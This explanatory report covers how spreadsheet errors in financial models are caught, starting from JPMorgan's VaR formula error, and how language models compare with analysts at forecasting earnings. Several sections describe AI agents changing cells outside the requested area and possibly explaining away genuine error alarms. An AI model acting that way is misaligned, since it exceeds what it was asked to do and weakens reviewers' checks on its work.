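After the losses, the bank's reviewers found several errors in the model. *The Importance of Excel* (Kwak, 2013) quotes the task force's description of the most striking one. The spreadsheet subtracted an old rate from a new one, then "divided by their sum instead of their average". The rates were apparently hazard rates, which express how likely a company is to default.

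Suppose a rate rises from 4 to 6:

| | Calculation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer intended | (6 − 4) / 5 | 40% |
| What the spreadsheet did | (6 − 4) / 10 | 20% |

The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the formula halved every change. Volatility measures how widely such changes vary, so it halved too. VaR rises and falls with volatility, and the task force concluded that the error had probably lowered VaR.

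The new model also halved the CIO's VaR, and this formula was one of several faults that lowered it. Kwak notes that the model gave thinly traded contracts the same price from one day to the next, which made them look more stable than they were. The subcommittee also mentions faulty estimates of correlation. Neither source separates the formula's effect from that of the other faults.

Kwak's main point is that people look for errors when a result is inconvenient. If the mistake had doubled the VaR, the traders would have hit their limit and someone would have inspected the model. The error instead gave them more room under the limit, so it attracted no such attention, and Hagan did not discover the faulty results until April or May. The same bias can affect a deal model. An analyst will probably search for a mistake if an LBO shows a disappointing return, but has less reason to if the return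 just clears the fund's target.

### What the error contributed to the loss

VaR only measures risk, so the formula lost no money by itself, but the understated VaR removed a constraint on the traders. Bruno Iksil, who ran the portfolio, wrote in March that the need to reduce VaR had kept the portfolio from taking on as much risk as it should have. Its net size grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later. The subcommittee concluded that this growth would have been impossible without the new model, and Dimon testified that the model had "contributed to what happened".

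A correct formula might not have stopped the trades, though. When the old model showed a breach of the risk limit in January, the bank raised the limit and replaced the model. Managers also disregarded other warnings. At the end of February, one measure put the worst loss to expect over a year in stressed markets at $6.3 billion, very close to the eventual loss. A CIO risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage". The CIO broke its risk limits and loss thresholds more than 330 times in the first four months of the year.

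Tightening the VaR limit might not have been enough either. When the new model came in, someone at the bank recommended cutting the limit from $95 million to $70 million, but the bank did not change it. On 6 April, the CIO's VaR would have been $192 million under the old model but was $68 million under the new one, within even the lower limit.

Another calculation at the bank was misleading by design. The CIO's five-day loss total excluded any day when the loss exceeded the $70 million one-day threshold. If the CIO lost $80 million on Monday and $10 million on each of the next four days, it would report a five-day loss of $40 million instead of $120 million. A bank employee told a regulator that including the bad day would be a "double-penalty". A reviewer who only checked whether the formula followed the bank's rule would have found nothing wrong.

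### How many errors people find

JPMorgan's reviewers had little time, but people miss many errors even when looking for them is their only task. In an experiment Panko published in 1999, 60 students inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors. They then met in groups of three and found 83%.

A second or third reviewer helps, but less than one reviewer's success rate would suggest. If each person had an independent 63% chance of finding each error, at least one of the three would find it with probability 1 − 0.37³, or about 95%. The groups did worse than this, most likely because some errors are hard for everyone, so people tend to miss the same ones. The groups may also have talked themselves out of some correct findings.

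Galletta and colleagues ran similar experiments in the 1990s with accountants and business students, who found only about half of the planted errors. In one experiment, people who worked from a printout did better than those on screen. Panko also cites research on human error that found omissions especially hard to detect, which fits the suspicion that audits of finished spreadsheets undercount omissions.

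These spreadsheets were tiny compared with a three-statement model, and the participants knew they were looking for errors. A manager who skims a large workbook would probably find a smaller share of the errors. But a manager who knows the company may notice an implausible result that a student would accept.

### How many errors agents repair

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) includes 100 debugging tasks. Finance experts built correct workbooks from real business data, then planted ten types of error, such as double counting, wrong signs and mismatched units. The workbooks average 21 sheets, and the agent must find and repair the errors without being told their type or location.

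| Language model | Workbooks fully repaired | Cells corrected, average per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10% | 29% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 42% |

The first measure requires every cell in the workbook to match the experts' version, so an agent that repairs every error but also changes one cell it should have left alone gets no credit. The second measure doesn't count damage elsewhere in the workbook. It also doesn't give the share of errors found, because one wrong formula can affect hundreds of cells, and the average task requires changes to 657 cells.

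Both measures test repair as well as detection. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 87% of the cells affected by wrong signs, but only 27% of those affected by wrong averages. It did worst, at 18%, on formulas that display an error message such as #REF!, which means the formula refers to a cell that no longer exists. These errors are easy to find with a search, but it is hard to work out what the formula used to refer to. An agent could therefore be more useful for pointing out errors than the 12% suggests, particularly if someone who knows the model makes the repairs.

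In the researchers' analysis of failures across all types of task, the main causes were that Claude Opus 4.6 inspected too little of the workbook and chose the wrong cells to change. In one modelling task, it calculated a bank's book value per share with the correct textbook formula, but the formula's cell references didn't match the workbook's layout, and it got only 4% of the required cells right. A reviewing agent that works in the same way could "correct" a formula that was already right for that model.

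These results date from 26 March 2026, according to the leaderboard on Ma and colleagues' website, and developers have since released several stronger AI models. Newer agents score far higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on Vals AI's Excel Modeling Benchmark, so they are probably better at debugging too, though building a spreadsheet model and finding someone else's errors are different skills.

Earlier language models missed errors even in small spreadsheets. In *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, Thorne (2025) tested them on two. One was a simple profit and loss statement with "obvious" errors, such as a profit calculation that left out fixed costs. The other classifies triangles and contains four faulty formulas. In *The best and worst GenAIs for spreadsheets* (2025), an article from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), Thorne explains that even the models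 that found some errors in the profit and loss statement missed others. They missed most of the errors in the triangle spreadsheet.

Thorne's tests also show why an old set of planted errors can become a bad test. The language models solved a logic puzzle from Thorne's 2023 paper but failed when Thorne kept the logic and changed the names and setting. Thorne concluded that the original puzzle was probably in their training data. A bank testing a reviewing agent should therefore plant new errors in its own models.

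### A seller's test of its own product

Tracelight (2026), which sells AI software for spreadsheets, planted 480 errors in 80 complex Excel models and asked three systems to find them without editing anything. It reports that its own product found 68%, Claude Opus 4.8 found 37% and GPT-5.5 found 31%. Tracelight chose the Excel models, the errors and the grading method, so the size of its lead is a marketing claim. The other two scores are more believable as rough estimates, but Tracelight also had an interest in making those systems look weak.

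Even if the figures are right, a person would still have a lot to check. Each model had six planted errors on average. If a system had an independent 68% chance of finding each error, it would find all of them in only about 10% of models with six errors.

False alarms also take up reviewers' time. Claude Opus 4.8 reported more than 25 findings per model, of which only about two could have been planted errors, or roughly one in 11. Tracelight puts its own product's precision at roughly twice that, which would still be only one in five or six. Some of the other findings may have been real faults already in the models, but a reviewer would have to read them all to find out.

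The planted errors were mostly mechanical, such as broken links, sums that stop a row too early, and numbers typed over formulas. The test therefore gives little idea of how well the three systems would notice a missing cost or an indefensible growth rate.

### Checks that need no judgement

Ordinary software can run some checks on every cell, the same way each time, without a language model. Three kinds of check are particularly useful for financial models.

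**Balance tests** compare figures that must agree, such as the two sides of the balance sheet, or the closing cash on the cash flow statement and on the balance sheet. They miss any error that affects both figures equally. They also miss errors hidden by a plug, a number entered to force the figures to agree, as in some of the FrontierFinance models.

**Formula-pattern analysis** looks for cells whose formulas differ from their neighbours'. Cheng (2026), in *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models*, explains the notation behind it. Suppose column E contains the total price of each product, and E2 multiplies C2 by D2, the cells two and one to its left. E3 multiplies C3 by D3, so it has the same relative pattern. In Cheng's example, all 909 formulas in the column reduce to one pattern, so a typed number or a wrong reference in row 500 would stand out. Software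 can also check data types and flag a formula that adds a word to a number.

**Recalculation under changed inputs** tests whether the results respond as they should when the reviewer, for example, sets growth to zero, doubles the interest rate or removes the debt. A result that should change but doesn't is probably a number typed in place of a formula.

The made-up company from the first section shows how much these checks can miss. In each case below, assume that nothing else is wrong:

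| Error | Balance test | Formula patterns | Changed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typed number replaces one year's sales formula | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it if growth changes |
| Unpaid bills left out of the cash calculation only | Finds it | Misses it | Misses it without a balance test |
| Unpaid bills left out of the whole model | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Tax calculated before interest in every year | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it if the interest rate changes |
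| Growth of 4% where only 3% is defensible | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

JPMorgan's formula would probably have passed all three kinds of check. A risk calculation has no balance sheet to balance, and if the same wrong formula filled the whole column, no cell would have stood out. Changing the inputs would also have given plausible results. With an old rate of 4, raising the new rate from 6 to 8 would move the result from 20% to 33%, when it should move from 40% to 67%. Both go up, so a reviewer would have noticed the error only by working out the right answer by hand, though doing that once would have been enough.

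### Pairing fixed checks with an agent

Unlike fixed checks, an agent can compare a formula with what it is supposed to calculate. If a column's heading or the model's documentation describes a change relative to the average, an agent could notice that the formula divides by the sum. It could also compare the model with the loan agreement and point out that a fee is missing. But skipping sheets or stopping early was one of the main ways the agent failed in *SpreadsheetBench 2*, and fixed checks don't do either.

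In the Dartmouth audits, about 90% of the automatic flags were false alarms, and an AI agent could sort through the flags faster than a person. Software can also help an agent read a workbook. Cheng notes that language models are unreliable at reading large tables as raw text, and may give the wrong value when asked for a particular row and column. Cheng's software therefore starts by sending the model a summary that shortens each long column of identical formulas to a few lines. The model then requests the cells it needs in detail.

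Adding an AI agent to fixed checks helps only if the agent finds errors that the checks miss. Suppose the checks find 50% of the errors in a workbook and the agent finds 40%. If their successes are independent, together they find 70% (1 − 0.5 × 0.6). If the agent finds only errors the checks also find, the total stays at 50%. It therefore makes sense to use the agent for what the checks can't cover, such as omissions, the logic of each schedule and the source of each input.

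There is still little evidence for pairing. Cheng, whose company sells the software, reports that the summaries improved accuracy on 50 questions about spreadsheets, but answering a question is a different task from finding an unknown error.

An agent might also explain away a genuine alarm, so a failed check should stay open until the cell has been corrected or a person has accepted the agent's explanation. The agent should propose changes instead of making them. In a separate modelling test, Tracelight reported that GPT-5.5 changed about 65% more cells outside the requested area than its own product did. After each accepted repair, the firm can rerun the fixed checks and compare every output with the previous version. Using different language models for building and reviewing may also help, because an agent that misread a source once could easily misread it again.

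### Who answers for the model

None of this changes who is responsible when a model is wrong. In JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a regulatory filing, the bank's board said that Dimon bore "ultimate responsibility" for the failures behind the CIO's losses. It set his 2012 pay at $11.5 million, half the previous year's. The bank also replaced the CIO's senior managers and recovered pay from the people most directly involved.

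JPMorgan's model review fell short of what supervisors already expected. In April 2011, less than a year before the bank switched models, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It called for "effective challenge" of a bank's models, meaning criticism from people who understand the model, are independent of its developers and have enough authority to get it changed. It also called for banks to compare a model's output with actual results and to keep monitoring it after approval. JPMorgan nominally had a group of reviewers, but they approved the model under pressure from the people who wanted to use it.

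Supervisors can miss a bad model too. The bank had copied the OCC into emails about the change in January, and the OCC asked no questions. The OCC later called the bank's management of VaR models "weak" and unsafe. The subcommittee recommended that regulators investigate any new model that substantially lowers a bank's measured risk. Such investigations would help correct the bias that Kwak describes.

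For companies listed in the US, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also requires the chief executive and the finance chief to personally certify the company's financial reports, and management to assess its internal controls over financial reporting every year. A spreadsheet that feeds a figure into the accounts, such as the value of an acquired business, therefore needs controls over who can change it and who checks it, whether an analyst or an agent wrote its formulas. A model that a bank builds to pitch a deal to a client usually falls outside these rules, so its quality depends on the bank's own review.

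Professional bodies also advise checking AI-built models. ICAEW advises accountants to check AI output for accuracy and feasibility. Schnoor warns that the agents tested so far take shortcuts, build needlessly complex formulas, are "extremely overconfident" and may answer the same question differently when asked again. Schnoor's checklist includes whether the model has a sheet that flags errors automatically, a log of changes, and a record of the instructions given to the agent.

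Those records matter most when something goes wrong. JPMorgan's task force found that people had often changed the VaR model's formulas and code without adequate controls. With a proper log, the bank could have seen when the sum replaced the average, who made the change, and the first day the VaR was wrong.

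## Earnings forecasts by language models and by equity analysts

Forecasts of listed companies' earnings are easy to grade because the companies later publish the actual figures. In a widely discussed comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4 was right in 60% of cases about whether a company's earnings would rise or fall, compared with 53% for equity analysts. But one of the researchers withdrew the latest version of the paper in 2025. Always predicting a rise would probably also have beaten the analysts. In a 2026 test that asked how much a company would earn, 12 of 13 fairly small language models were less accurate than a typical analyst in more than half of cases.

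### GPT-4 predicts the direction

Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024), in *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 the accounts of 15,401 companies from 1968 to 2021, about 150,000 company-years. Each case contained two years of balance sheets and three years of income statements in a standard layout. The researchers removed the company's name and replaced the dates with labels such as "t" and "t − 1". GPT-4 had to predict whether earnings per share would rise or fall the next year.

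Their main prompt led GPT-4 through the steps an analyst would take:

1. Describe the notable changes in the accounts.
2. Calculate financial ratios, writing out each formula first.
3. Interpret the ratios.
4. Predict a rise or a fall, with a short rationale, a confidence score and a rough size (large, moderate or small).

To compare GPT-4 with analysts, the researchers used the 39,533 company-years for which at least three analysts had published forecasts. They took the median forecast and checked whether it was above or below the previous year's earnings.

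| Forecaster | Direction correct |
|---|---|
| Assume last year's direction continues | 49.1% |
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 52.3% |
| Analysts, within a month of the last annual results | 52.7% |
| Analysts, up to three months after | 56.0% |
| Analysts, four to six months after | 56.6% |
| GPT-4, step-by-step prompt | 60.4% |

GPT-4 did better than the analysts only when it followed the steps. With them, it also did better than the fifth of analysts with the best record in the previous year, who were right 56.8% of the time in the first month. It had only the accounts, while the analysts could also use news, industry knowledge and, in the later periods, one or two new quarterly reports.

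A conventional statistical model did just as well, though. The researchers trained a neural network on 59 financial measures and retrained it for each year on the previous five years of data. It was right 60.45% of the time on the full sample, compared with 60.31% for GPT-4. GPT-4 had the advantage of needing no training on past accounts. Accuracy differed more between language models than between GPT-4 and the neural network. On a random fifth of the sample, GPT-4 was right 61% of the time, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 59% and the older GPT-3.5 52%.

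These figures come from the November 2024 version of the paper, which is still online. Nikolaev withdrew a newer version in February 2025. Kim and colleagues also took down a policy brief on the research, with a notice that it was under revision and would probably return. The notice contains no further explanation. The results are provisional until a revised paper appears.

### Why the analysts' score is a low bar

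Earnings rose in 55.5% of the company-years in the full sample, and about as often in the sample with analysts. Someone who predicted a rise every time would therefore have been right about 55% of the time. That is more accurate than the analysts' first-month forecasts and within about five percentage points of GPT-4's accuracy.

The analysts look this weak partly because they were forecasting an amount rather than a direction. The researchers converted each amount into "rise" or "fall". Suppose a company earned $1.00 a share last year and earns $0.99 this year. An analyst who forecast $1.01 missed by only two cents but got the direction wrong, while one who forecast $0.60 missed by 39 cents but got the direction right.

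Analysts also tend to forecast "street" earnings, which leave out some one-off items, whereas the researchers graded their forecasts against earnings under official accounting rules. This probably matters less, because the two measures moved in the same direction about 90% of the time and the results were similar when the researchers removed the other cases.

### Look-ahead bias

A more serious worry is that GPT-4's training data may have included some of the answers. Suppose someone gives it a bank's 2007 accounts and asks whether profit will rise in 2008. It could predict a fall without using the accounts, because its training data cover the 2008 financial crisis. An analyst forecasting in early 2008 did not have that information. False accuracy that comes from having information from after the forecast date is called look-ahead bias.

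A little memory is enough to distort a comparison this close. Let *m* be the share of cases in which the language model remembers the outcome, and *s* its accuracy in the rest:

accuracy = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *s*

If GPT-4 were no better at forecasting than the analysts (*s* = 52.7%), it would reach 60.4% accuracy if it had memorised only about 16% of the outcomes.

Language models memorize financial data. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes an experiment in which Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu asked a language model for specific past values of economic and financial variables. For dates before its training ended, it often reproduced them almost exactly. Telling it to use only what people knew at the time did not prevent this.

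The same problem affects tests of agents that build whole financial models. BankerToolBench keeps later documents out of the agent's files, but it can't remove later events from the language model's training data. If an agent is asked to value a company as of 2024, its model may have been trained on the company's 2025 results.

### Whether hiding names and dates cures it

Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev's main defence was that GPT-4 could not identify a company from its accounts. To test this, they asked it for the ten most likely company names for each of 10,000 sets of accounts. The right name was among them 0.07% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random from the companies in the data. GPT-4 nearly always named the same famous companies, such as Tesla and Amazon. It got the year right in 3% of cases, and almost always guessed 2019, 2020 or 2021.

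GPT-4's accuracy also dropped sharply in 1974, 2008–09 and 2020, when an oil shock, a financial crisis and a pandemic hit earnings. If it had recognised those years, it should have done unusually well in them. Hiding names and dates therefore seems to have worked reasonably well when the data were only columns of numbers.

Hiding a company's identity works much less well for text. If a report discusses theme parks, a film studio and a streaming service, the company is easy to identify even without its name. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found that hiding identifying details did not stop language models from recalling past values.

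Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) report a result that looks more encouraging. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, they used Qwen3-32B, an open language model, to rank companies by how their share prices would react to a quarterly report. They then repeated the test with names, stock symbols, dates and years replaced by placeholders. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings fell only slightly, from 0.076 to 0.072 (1 would be perfect). They conclude that the predictions did not depend on explicit identifiers. But the rest of the text was unchanged, so the model might still have recognised some companies.

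Differences between scores with and without names are also hard to interpret. Glasserman and Lin (2024) point out in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* that a name can hurt a forecast as well as help it. They call the harmful effect "distraction", meaning that a language model's general knowledge of a company interferes with its reading of a particular piece of news. If hiding the names removes three points of false accuracy but gains back three points lost to distraction, the score stays the same, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that there was no look-ahead bias.

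### Results published after training ended

The cleanest solution is to forecast results that did not exist when the language model's training ended. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on how economists can use these systems, argues that researchers can manage such leaks through their choice of language model and study design. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* offers a way to diagnose the bias rather than remove it.

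Kim and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 whose training data ended in April 2023. To test it on later results, they gave it companies' 2022 accounts and asked about 2023 earnings, which the companies published in early 2024. GPT-4 was right 58.96% of the time, and the neural network was right 59.10% of the time.

The 2023 comparison with the neural network is the paper's best evidence against look-ahead bias. The neural network was trained only on earlier years, so its training data did not include the outcomes. If memorised outcomes had raised GPT-4's accuracy before 2023, GPT-4 should have fallen further behind the neural network in 2023. Instead, it was 0.14 points behind both in the full sample and in 2023. But one year is limited evidence, because companies' earnings tend to rise and fall together with the economy, and GPT-4's accuracy was 59% for 2019 but 54% for 2021.

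*FinCutBench* (2026) applies similar reasoning to quarterly earnings of large US companies. It compares each language model's answers for quarters before and after its training cutoff, and gives the same questions to an older model, Qwen2.5-72B. If the later quarters are harder to predict, both models should do worse on them. If only the newer model does worse, it was probably relying on memory for the earlier ones. Each question has one version that asks for the figure from memory and two that ask for a forecast.

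The benchmark also leaves out quarters that nobody could reasonably forecast. It drops a question if a one-off item, such as a legal settlement, changes earnings per share by at least five cents and by at least half of a baseline. The baseline is the larger, ignoring minus signs, of earnings per share in the same quarter of the previous year and the median of the last four quarters. For a company that earned $1.00 a share a year ago and has a median of $0.80, the threshold is $0.50, so a settlement that costs $0.60 a share would rule out the quarter.

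A language model's good record on ten years of past earnings could mostly reflect results memorised from its training data. Only results published after those data end avoid this problem, and each new model starts with none, so the reliable records are short. If a model's training data end in June 2026, for example, it can be tested on only two rounds of quarterly results by December. A research department could build its own record by saving an agent's forecasts before each round of results and grading them alongside its analysts' forecasts.

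### From direction to amount

Valuing a company requires a forecast of how much it will earn, not just whether earnings will rise. If a company earned $1.00 a share last year, forecasts of $1.02 and $1.40 both predict a rise, but at 15 times earnings the share would be worth $15.30 under the first and $21.00 under the second.

GPT-4's rough estimates of the size of the change were no substitute for this. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev used them mainly to test whether GPT-4 predicted the direction more accurately when it forecast a large change. It did, but only slightly, with 62% correct for large changes and 60% for small ones. They also report that buying the shares GPT-4 was most confident about, and betting against those it predicted would do worst, would have earned over 12% a year more than a standard model of returns explains. Nearly all the years tested fell before GPT-4's training ended,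 so that result holds only if there was no look-ahead bias.

Wang and colleagues asked 13 open language models, five of them specialised in finance, to forecast the amount of US companies' earnings per share for the next quarter. The researchers used nearly 46,000 quarterly reports filed between 2001 and 2024. In the main comparison, they gave the models management's discussion of the latest quarter, the company's rank on measures such as revenue and debt, and a summary of analysts' forecasts.

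On average, the language models' forecasts fell near the middle of the analysts' range, at the 43rd percentile. For individual companies, however, they often fell outside that range, with 35% below every analyst's forecast and 24% above every analyst's forecast. The best models came closer to the actual figure than the median analyst did in 40% to 43% of cases, whereas a typical analyst would do so in about half.

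The language models did worse than the analysts despite having two advantages. They could read the new quarterly report, while the analysts had made their forecasts before the company filed it. Many of the results may also have been in the models' training data. But the models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters (the numbers a language model learns in training). The leading systems of late 2026 are much more capable and might do better.

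The researchers also gave the language models the analysts' average forecast, or consensus, and asked them only to adjust it. This raised the share of forecasts within the analysts' range from 41.1% to 59.5%, but did not make the forecasts reliably better. The share that beat the median analyst rose by an insignificant 1.2 percentage points, and only one model beat the median analyst in more than half of its forecasts (52.5%). The share that beat the best analyst fell by 7.4 percentage points, as would be expected of forecasts that stay close to the consensus.

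According to the paper, average error rose by 10.8 per share, but a typical company can't have seen a rise that large. The adjustment could be at most 3 in either direction, so the consensus must have been off by an average of at least 7.8 more than the forecasts made without it. A few companies with extreme per-share figures probably account for most of that. The comparisons with analysts are more trustworthy because an extreme case counts no more than any other.

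Language models may forecast earnings no better from press releases than from quarterly reports. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev cite a 2023 study by Li and others in which GPT predicted earnings from press releases less accurately than analysts did.

### Combining analysts and machines

Analysts and machines can both be useful even if one is more accurate, because they make different mistakes. Suppose an analyst and a machine each typically miss a company's earnings by 10 cents a share, with no tendency to be too high or too low. If *r* is the correlation between their errors, the typical error of their average is

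10 cents × √((1 + *r*) / 2)

If an analyst and a language model each have a typical forecast error of 10 cents, averaging their forecasts reduces the error to 7.1 cents when their errors are uncorrelated (*r* = 0), but only to 9.5 cents when the correlation is 0.8. A language model that stays close to the consensus is therefore of little use as a second opinion. Averaging would also help less if every analyst relied on the same language model.

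GPT-4's errors differed from the analysts'. Both were less accurate for small and loss-making companies, but the analysts coped better, probably because they knew things that weren't in the accounts. GPT-4's predictions added more to the analysts' forecasts when analysts disagreed with one another or were likely to be biased. A statistical model that used both sets of predictions explained 8.9% of the variation in whether earnings rose, compared with 7.0% for GPT-4's alone.

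The best-known study of such combinations, *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), concerns share prices. Its "AI analyst", trained on company disclosures, industry trends and economic data, predicted stock returns (investors' gains or losses on a share) more accurately than most analysts. This doesn't show that it would forecast earnings better. A share price already reflects the earnings investors expect, so a good earnings forecast can still be a poor guide to the return.

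The machine did best when there was a lot of clear information to process. Analysts did better when the forecast depended on knowing how a company or industry works, for example when a company was in financial trouble or much of its value lay in intangible assets such as patents and brands. The machine's lead narrowed over time, which Cao and colleagues link to analysts' growing access to AI at their own firms and to "alternative data", such as satellite images of shop car parks.

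The researchers then gave the machine the analysts' forecasts as an extra input. *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023), their article in IR Impact, reports that the combination beat 57.8% of analysts' forecasts, and beat the machine alone in most years. The machine alone must therefore have had only a modest margin over the analysts.

The combination also made far fewer extreme errors, which may matter more to an investor than a small gain in average accuracy. A simple average can reduce such errors because it is never further off than the worse of the two forecasts. If a company earns $1.00 a share and the forecasts are $1.60 and $0.95, the average is about $1.28, which is closer than the first forecast but not as close as the second.

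The analysts in this study never saw the machine's forecasts, although the machine used theirs. The 57.8% figure therefore doesn't show how well analysts would do with such a tool, because they might ignore its forecast when it is right or accept it when it is wrong.

### What analysts supply besides a number

Analysts can also question a company's managers. If unsold stock has doubled, an analyst can ask the finance chief whether customers have stopped buying or a new product is about to launch. A language model that sees only the filings has to infer the answer. But analysts who want to keep this access have a reason not to publish gloomy forecasts. They therefore don't always try to be as accurate as they can, which makes them an easier benchmark for a model to beat.

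Investors also treat analysts' consensus forecast as a measure of what the market expects, and judge a company's results against it. Even a perfect machine forecast of earnings would not replace it in that role, because investors would still need to know what other investors had expected.

Clients also want an argument they can question. GPT-4 wrote a closing rationale for each prediction, but it added little predictive information. A neural network that Kim and colleagues trained only on GPT-4's written analysis predicted the direction of earnings correctly 59.0% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 55.7% without the ratio analysis, but only to 58.9% without the rationale. A client who wanted to challenge a forecast would therefore do better to start with the ratios than with the rationale. GPT-4's stated confidence was also a weak guide to accuracy. The quarter of predictions with the highest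 stated confidence were right only 2.6 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest.

A fluent summary can also hide errors in a model's written reasoning. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, tested stock predictions from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity with three kinds of prompt, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. They found recurring faults, such as misunderstood financial concepts, mistakes carried over from one step to the next, and outdated information. An analyst who presents a model's forecast to a client has to check for these faults as well as arithmetic errors.

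## Forecasts and scenarios inside companies

Companies also forecast their own revenue and cash, and software has done part of this work for years. By 2018, an automated system at Microsoft was more accurate than the finance staff's forecasts about 70% of the time. Agents can now recompute a model under thousands of assumptions in seconds. But someone still has to decide which assumptions to test and how uncertain each one is, and neither people nor language models do this reliably. When finance chiefs gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the stock market's return, they were right only 36% of the time.

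### Microsoft's automated revenue forecast

Around 2015, human judgement drove most of the revenue forecasts in Microsoft's finance division, according to *Curriculum Learning in Deep Neural Networks for Financial Forecasting* (2019). Barker, Gajewar and colleagues (2018), in *Secure and Automated Enterprise Revenue Forecasting*, describe the system they built to forecast all of the company's revenue, about $85 billion in 2016. It covers about 30 products and works as follows:

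1. Standard statistical methods project each product's trend and seasonal pattern.
2. Four machine-learning methods take those projections, recent revenue and outside data, such as the deals that sales staff are working on, and produce their own forecasts.
3. The system replays the past. It trains on data up to the end of 2010, say, and forecasts the quarters of 2011, then moves forward one quarter and repeats.
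4. It picks the method with the smallest errors in these replays. An error counts half as much for each quarter further back.
5. It uses the same errors to put a range around the forecast.

Over four quarters, the automated forecasts for Microsoft's three business segments were more accurate than the manual ones about 70% of the time. If there was one forecast per segment per quarter, that is 12 comparisons, and two equally accurate methods would produce a result of at least eight out of 12 in favour of the automated forecasts about one time in five. The average error was also lower in all three segments, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

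Barker and colleagues also report average accuracy of 98% to 99%, which is less impressive than it sounds because repeating last year's figure is about 98% accurate for a product whose revenue grows by 2% a year. Their main measure accounts for this by dividing a forecast's average error by the average error of a simple rule that repeats the figure from the same quarter a year earlier. If the rule's average error is 8 and the forecast's is 2, the score is 0.25.

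Microsoft's forecast ranges may have been the more unusual achievement. Forecasting software often bases ranges on how well a model fits its training data, which makes them too narrow. Barker and colleagues cite a study in which such 95% ranges contained the actual figure only 71% to 87% of the time. Microsoft based its ranges on errors for quarters outside the model's training data, and in a two-quarter check, actual revenue fell inside them about as often as it should have.

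The system produced forecasts in hours instead of weeks. Staff still made their own forecasts, using the system to improve them and judge their risk. Microsoft also used it to help prepare guidance for investors and manage sales. It worked less well for products with less than three years of history, where forecasters have to rely more on judgement. In the talk *How to successfully reinvent productivity in finance with machine learning*, team member Conners (2018) stressed that the change also required new skills, new roles and realistic expectations among executives.

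### Forecasting models that need no fitting

Microsoft kept improving its methods, and the 2019 paper on neural networks reported forecasts about 30% more accurate than those of the system then in use. A newer approach uses a pretrained time-series model instead of training one on the company's data. The model has already learned from a large collection of series, such as electricity use and exchange rates. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) explains that it forecasts a new series from that series' history without re-estimating its parameters.

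These models do well against simple statistical methods. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026) compared the two on 30 datasets, using the same kind of error score as Microsoft. The best pretrained model had an average error of 0.88, compared with 1.41 for the best of four simple methods. A few difficult datasets dominate those averages, so the exact gap means little. The best simple method was a naive rule, the simplest of the four, and it beat the other three on seven of the datasets. A planning team should therefore try the simple methods before paying for anything else.

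Researchers disagree about whether pretrained models beat a model tuned to the data. *t0* (2026), which introduces its own pretrained model, reports that the best ones now do so on public benchmarks. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) cites benchmarks on which they do not, and on which they do worse than statistical methods when data arrive at irregular intervals. Findings also conflict on whether adapting a pretrained model to a company's own data helps. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026) found that adaptation consistently improved accuracy, but in the 30-dataset comparison, lightweight adaptation made all five models tested slightly worse on average.

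A company can answer the question for itself by backtesting forecasts on its own historical data, as Microsoft did. Look-ahead bias is less of a problem here than with listed companies' earnings, because a model's training data is unlikely to include unpublished revenue by product and region. The model may still have learned the timing of the 2020 slump from other data series.

The more basic limit is that most pretrained models take only one series as input, so their forecasts can't account for the company's plan to raise prices in March or its largest customer having given notice. The newest version of the model in *t0* accepts extra inputs of this kind, and its lead was largest on tasks that included them.

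### Agents in corporate planning teams

Agents can take on more of the work around a forecast, such as collecting data and explaining why results differ from the plan. Microsoft's *Financial Planning & Analysis* says its planning teams often needed four weeks a quarter to prepare data and build models, and two more to write commentary. If that was still true after 2018, automating the forecast had left most of the work in place. Microsoft now promotes Copilot for rolling a forecast forward with newly approved assumptions and for finding the five largest gaps between results and plan. It says its own finance staff use Copilot in Excel, but gives no accuracy figures.

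In *Putting AI To The Test* (2026), the consultancy Ankura gave five spreadsheet tools the same instructions for building three workbooks about a fictional retailer with $180 million in revenue. The workbooks included a long-range plan and a 13-week cash forecast, which companies use to check that they can pay their bills each week. Every tool built a complete-looking model in seven to ten minutes, but none was ready to use. Each had errors in basic formulas or an incomplete or inconsistent structure. Ankura used a single prompt with no follow-up, and thinks several rounds of instructions would probably have given better results.

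Shortcut (2026), which sells the tool that came first, published what it says are Ankura's scores:

| Tool | Long-range plan | 13-week cash forecast | Customer profitability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut Pro | 3.8 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude for Excel | 3.1 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT in Excel | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Shortcut Free | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

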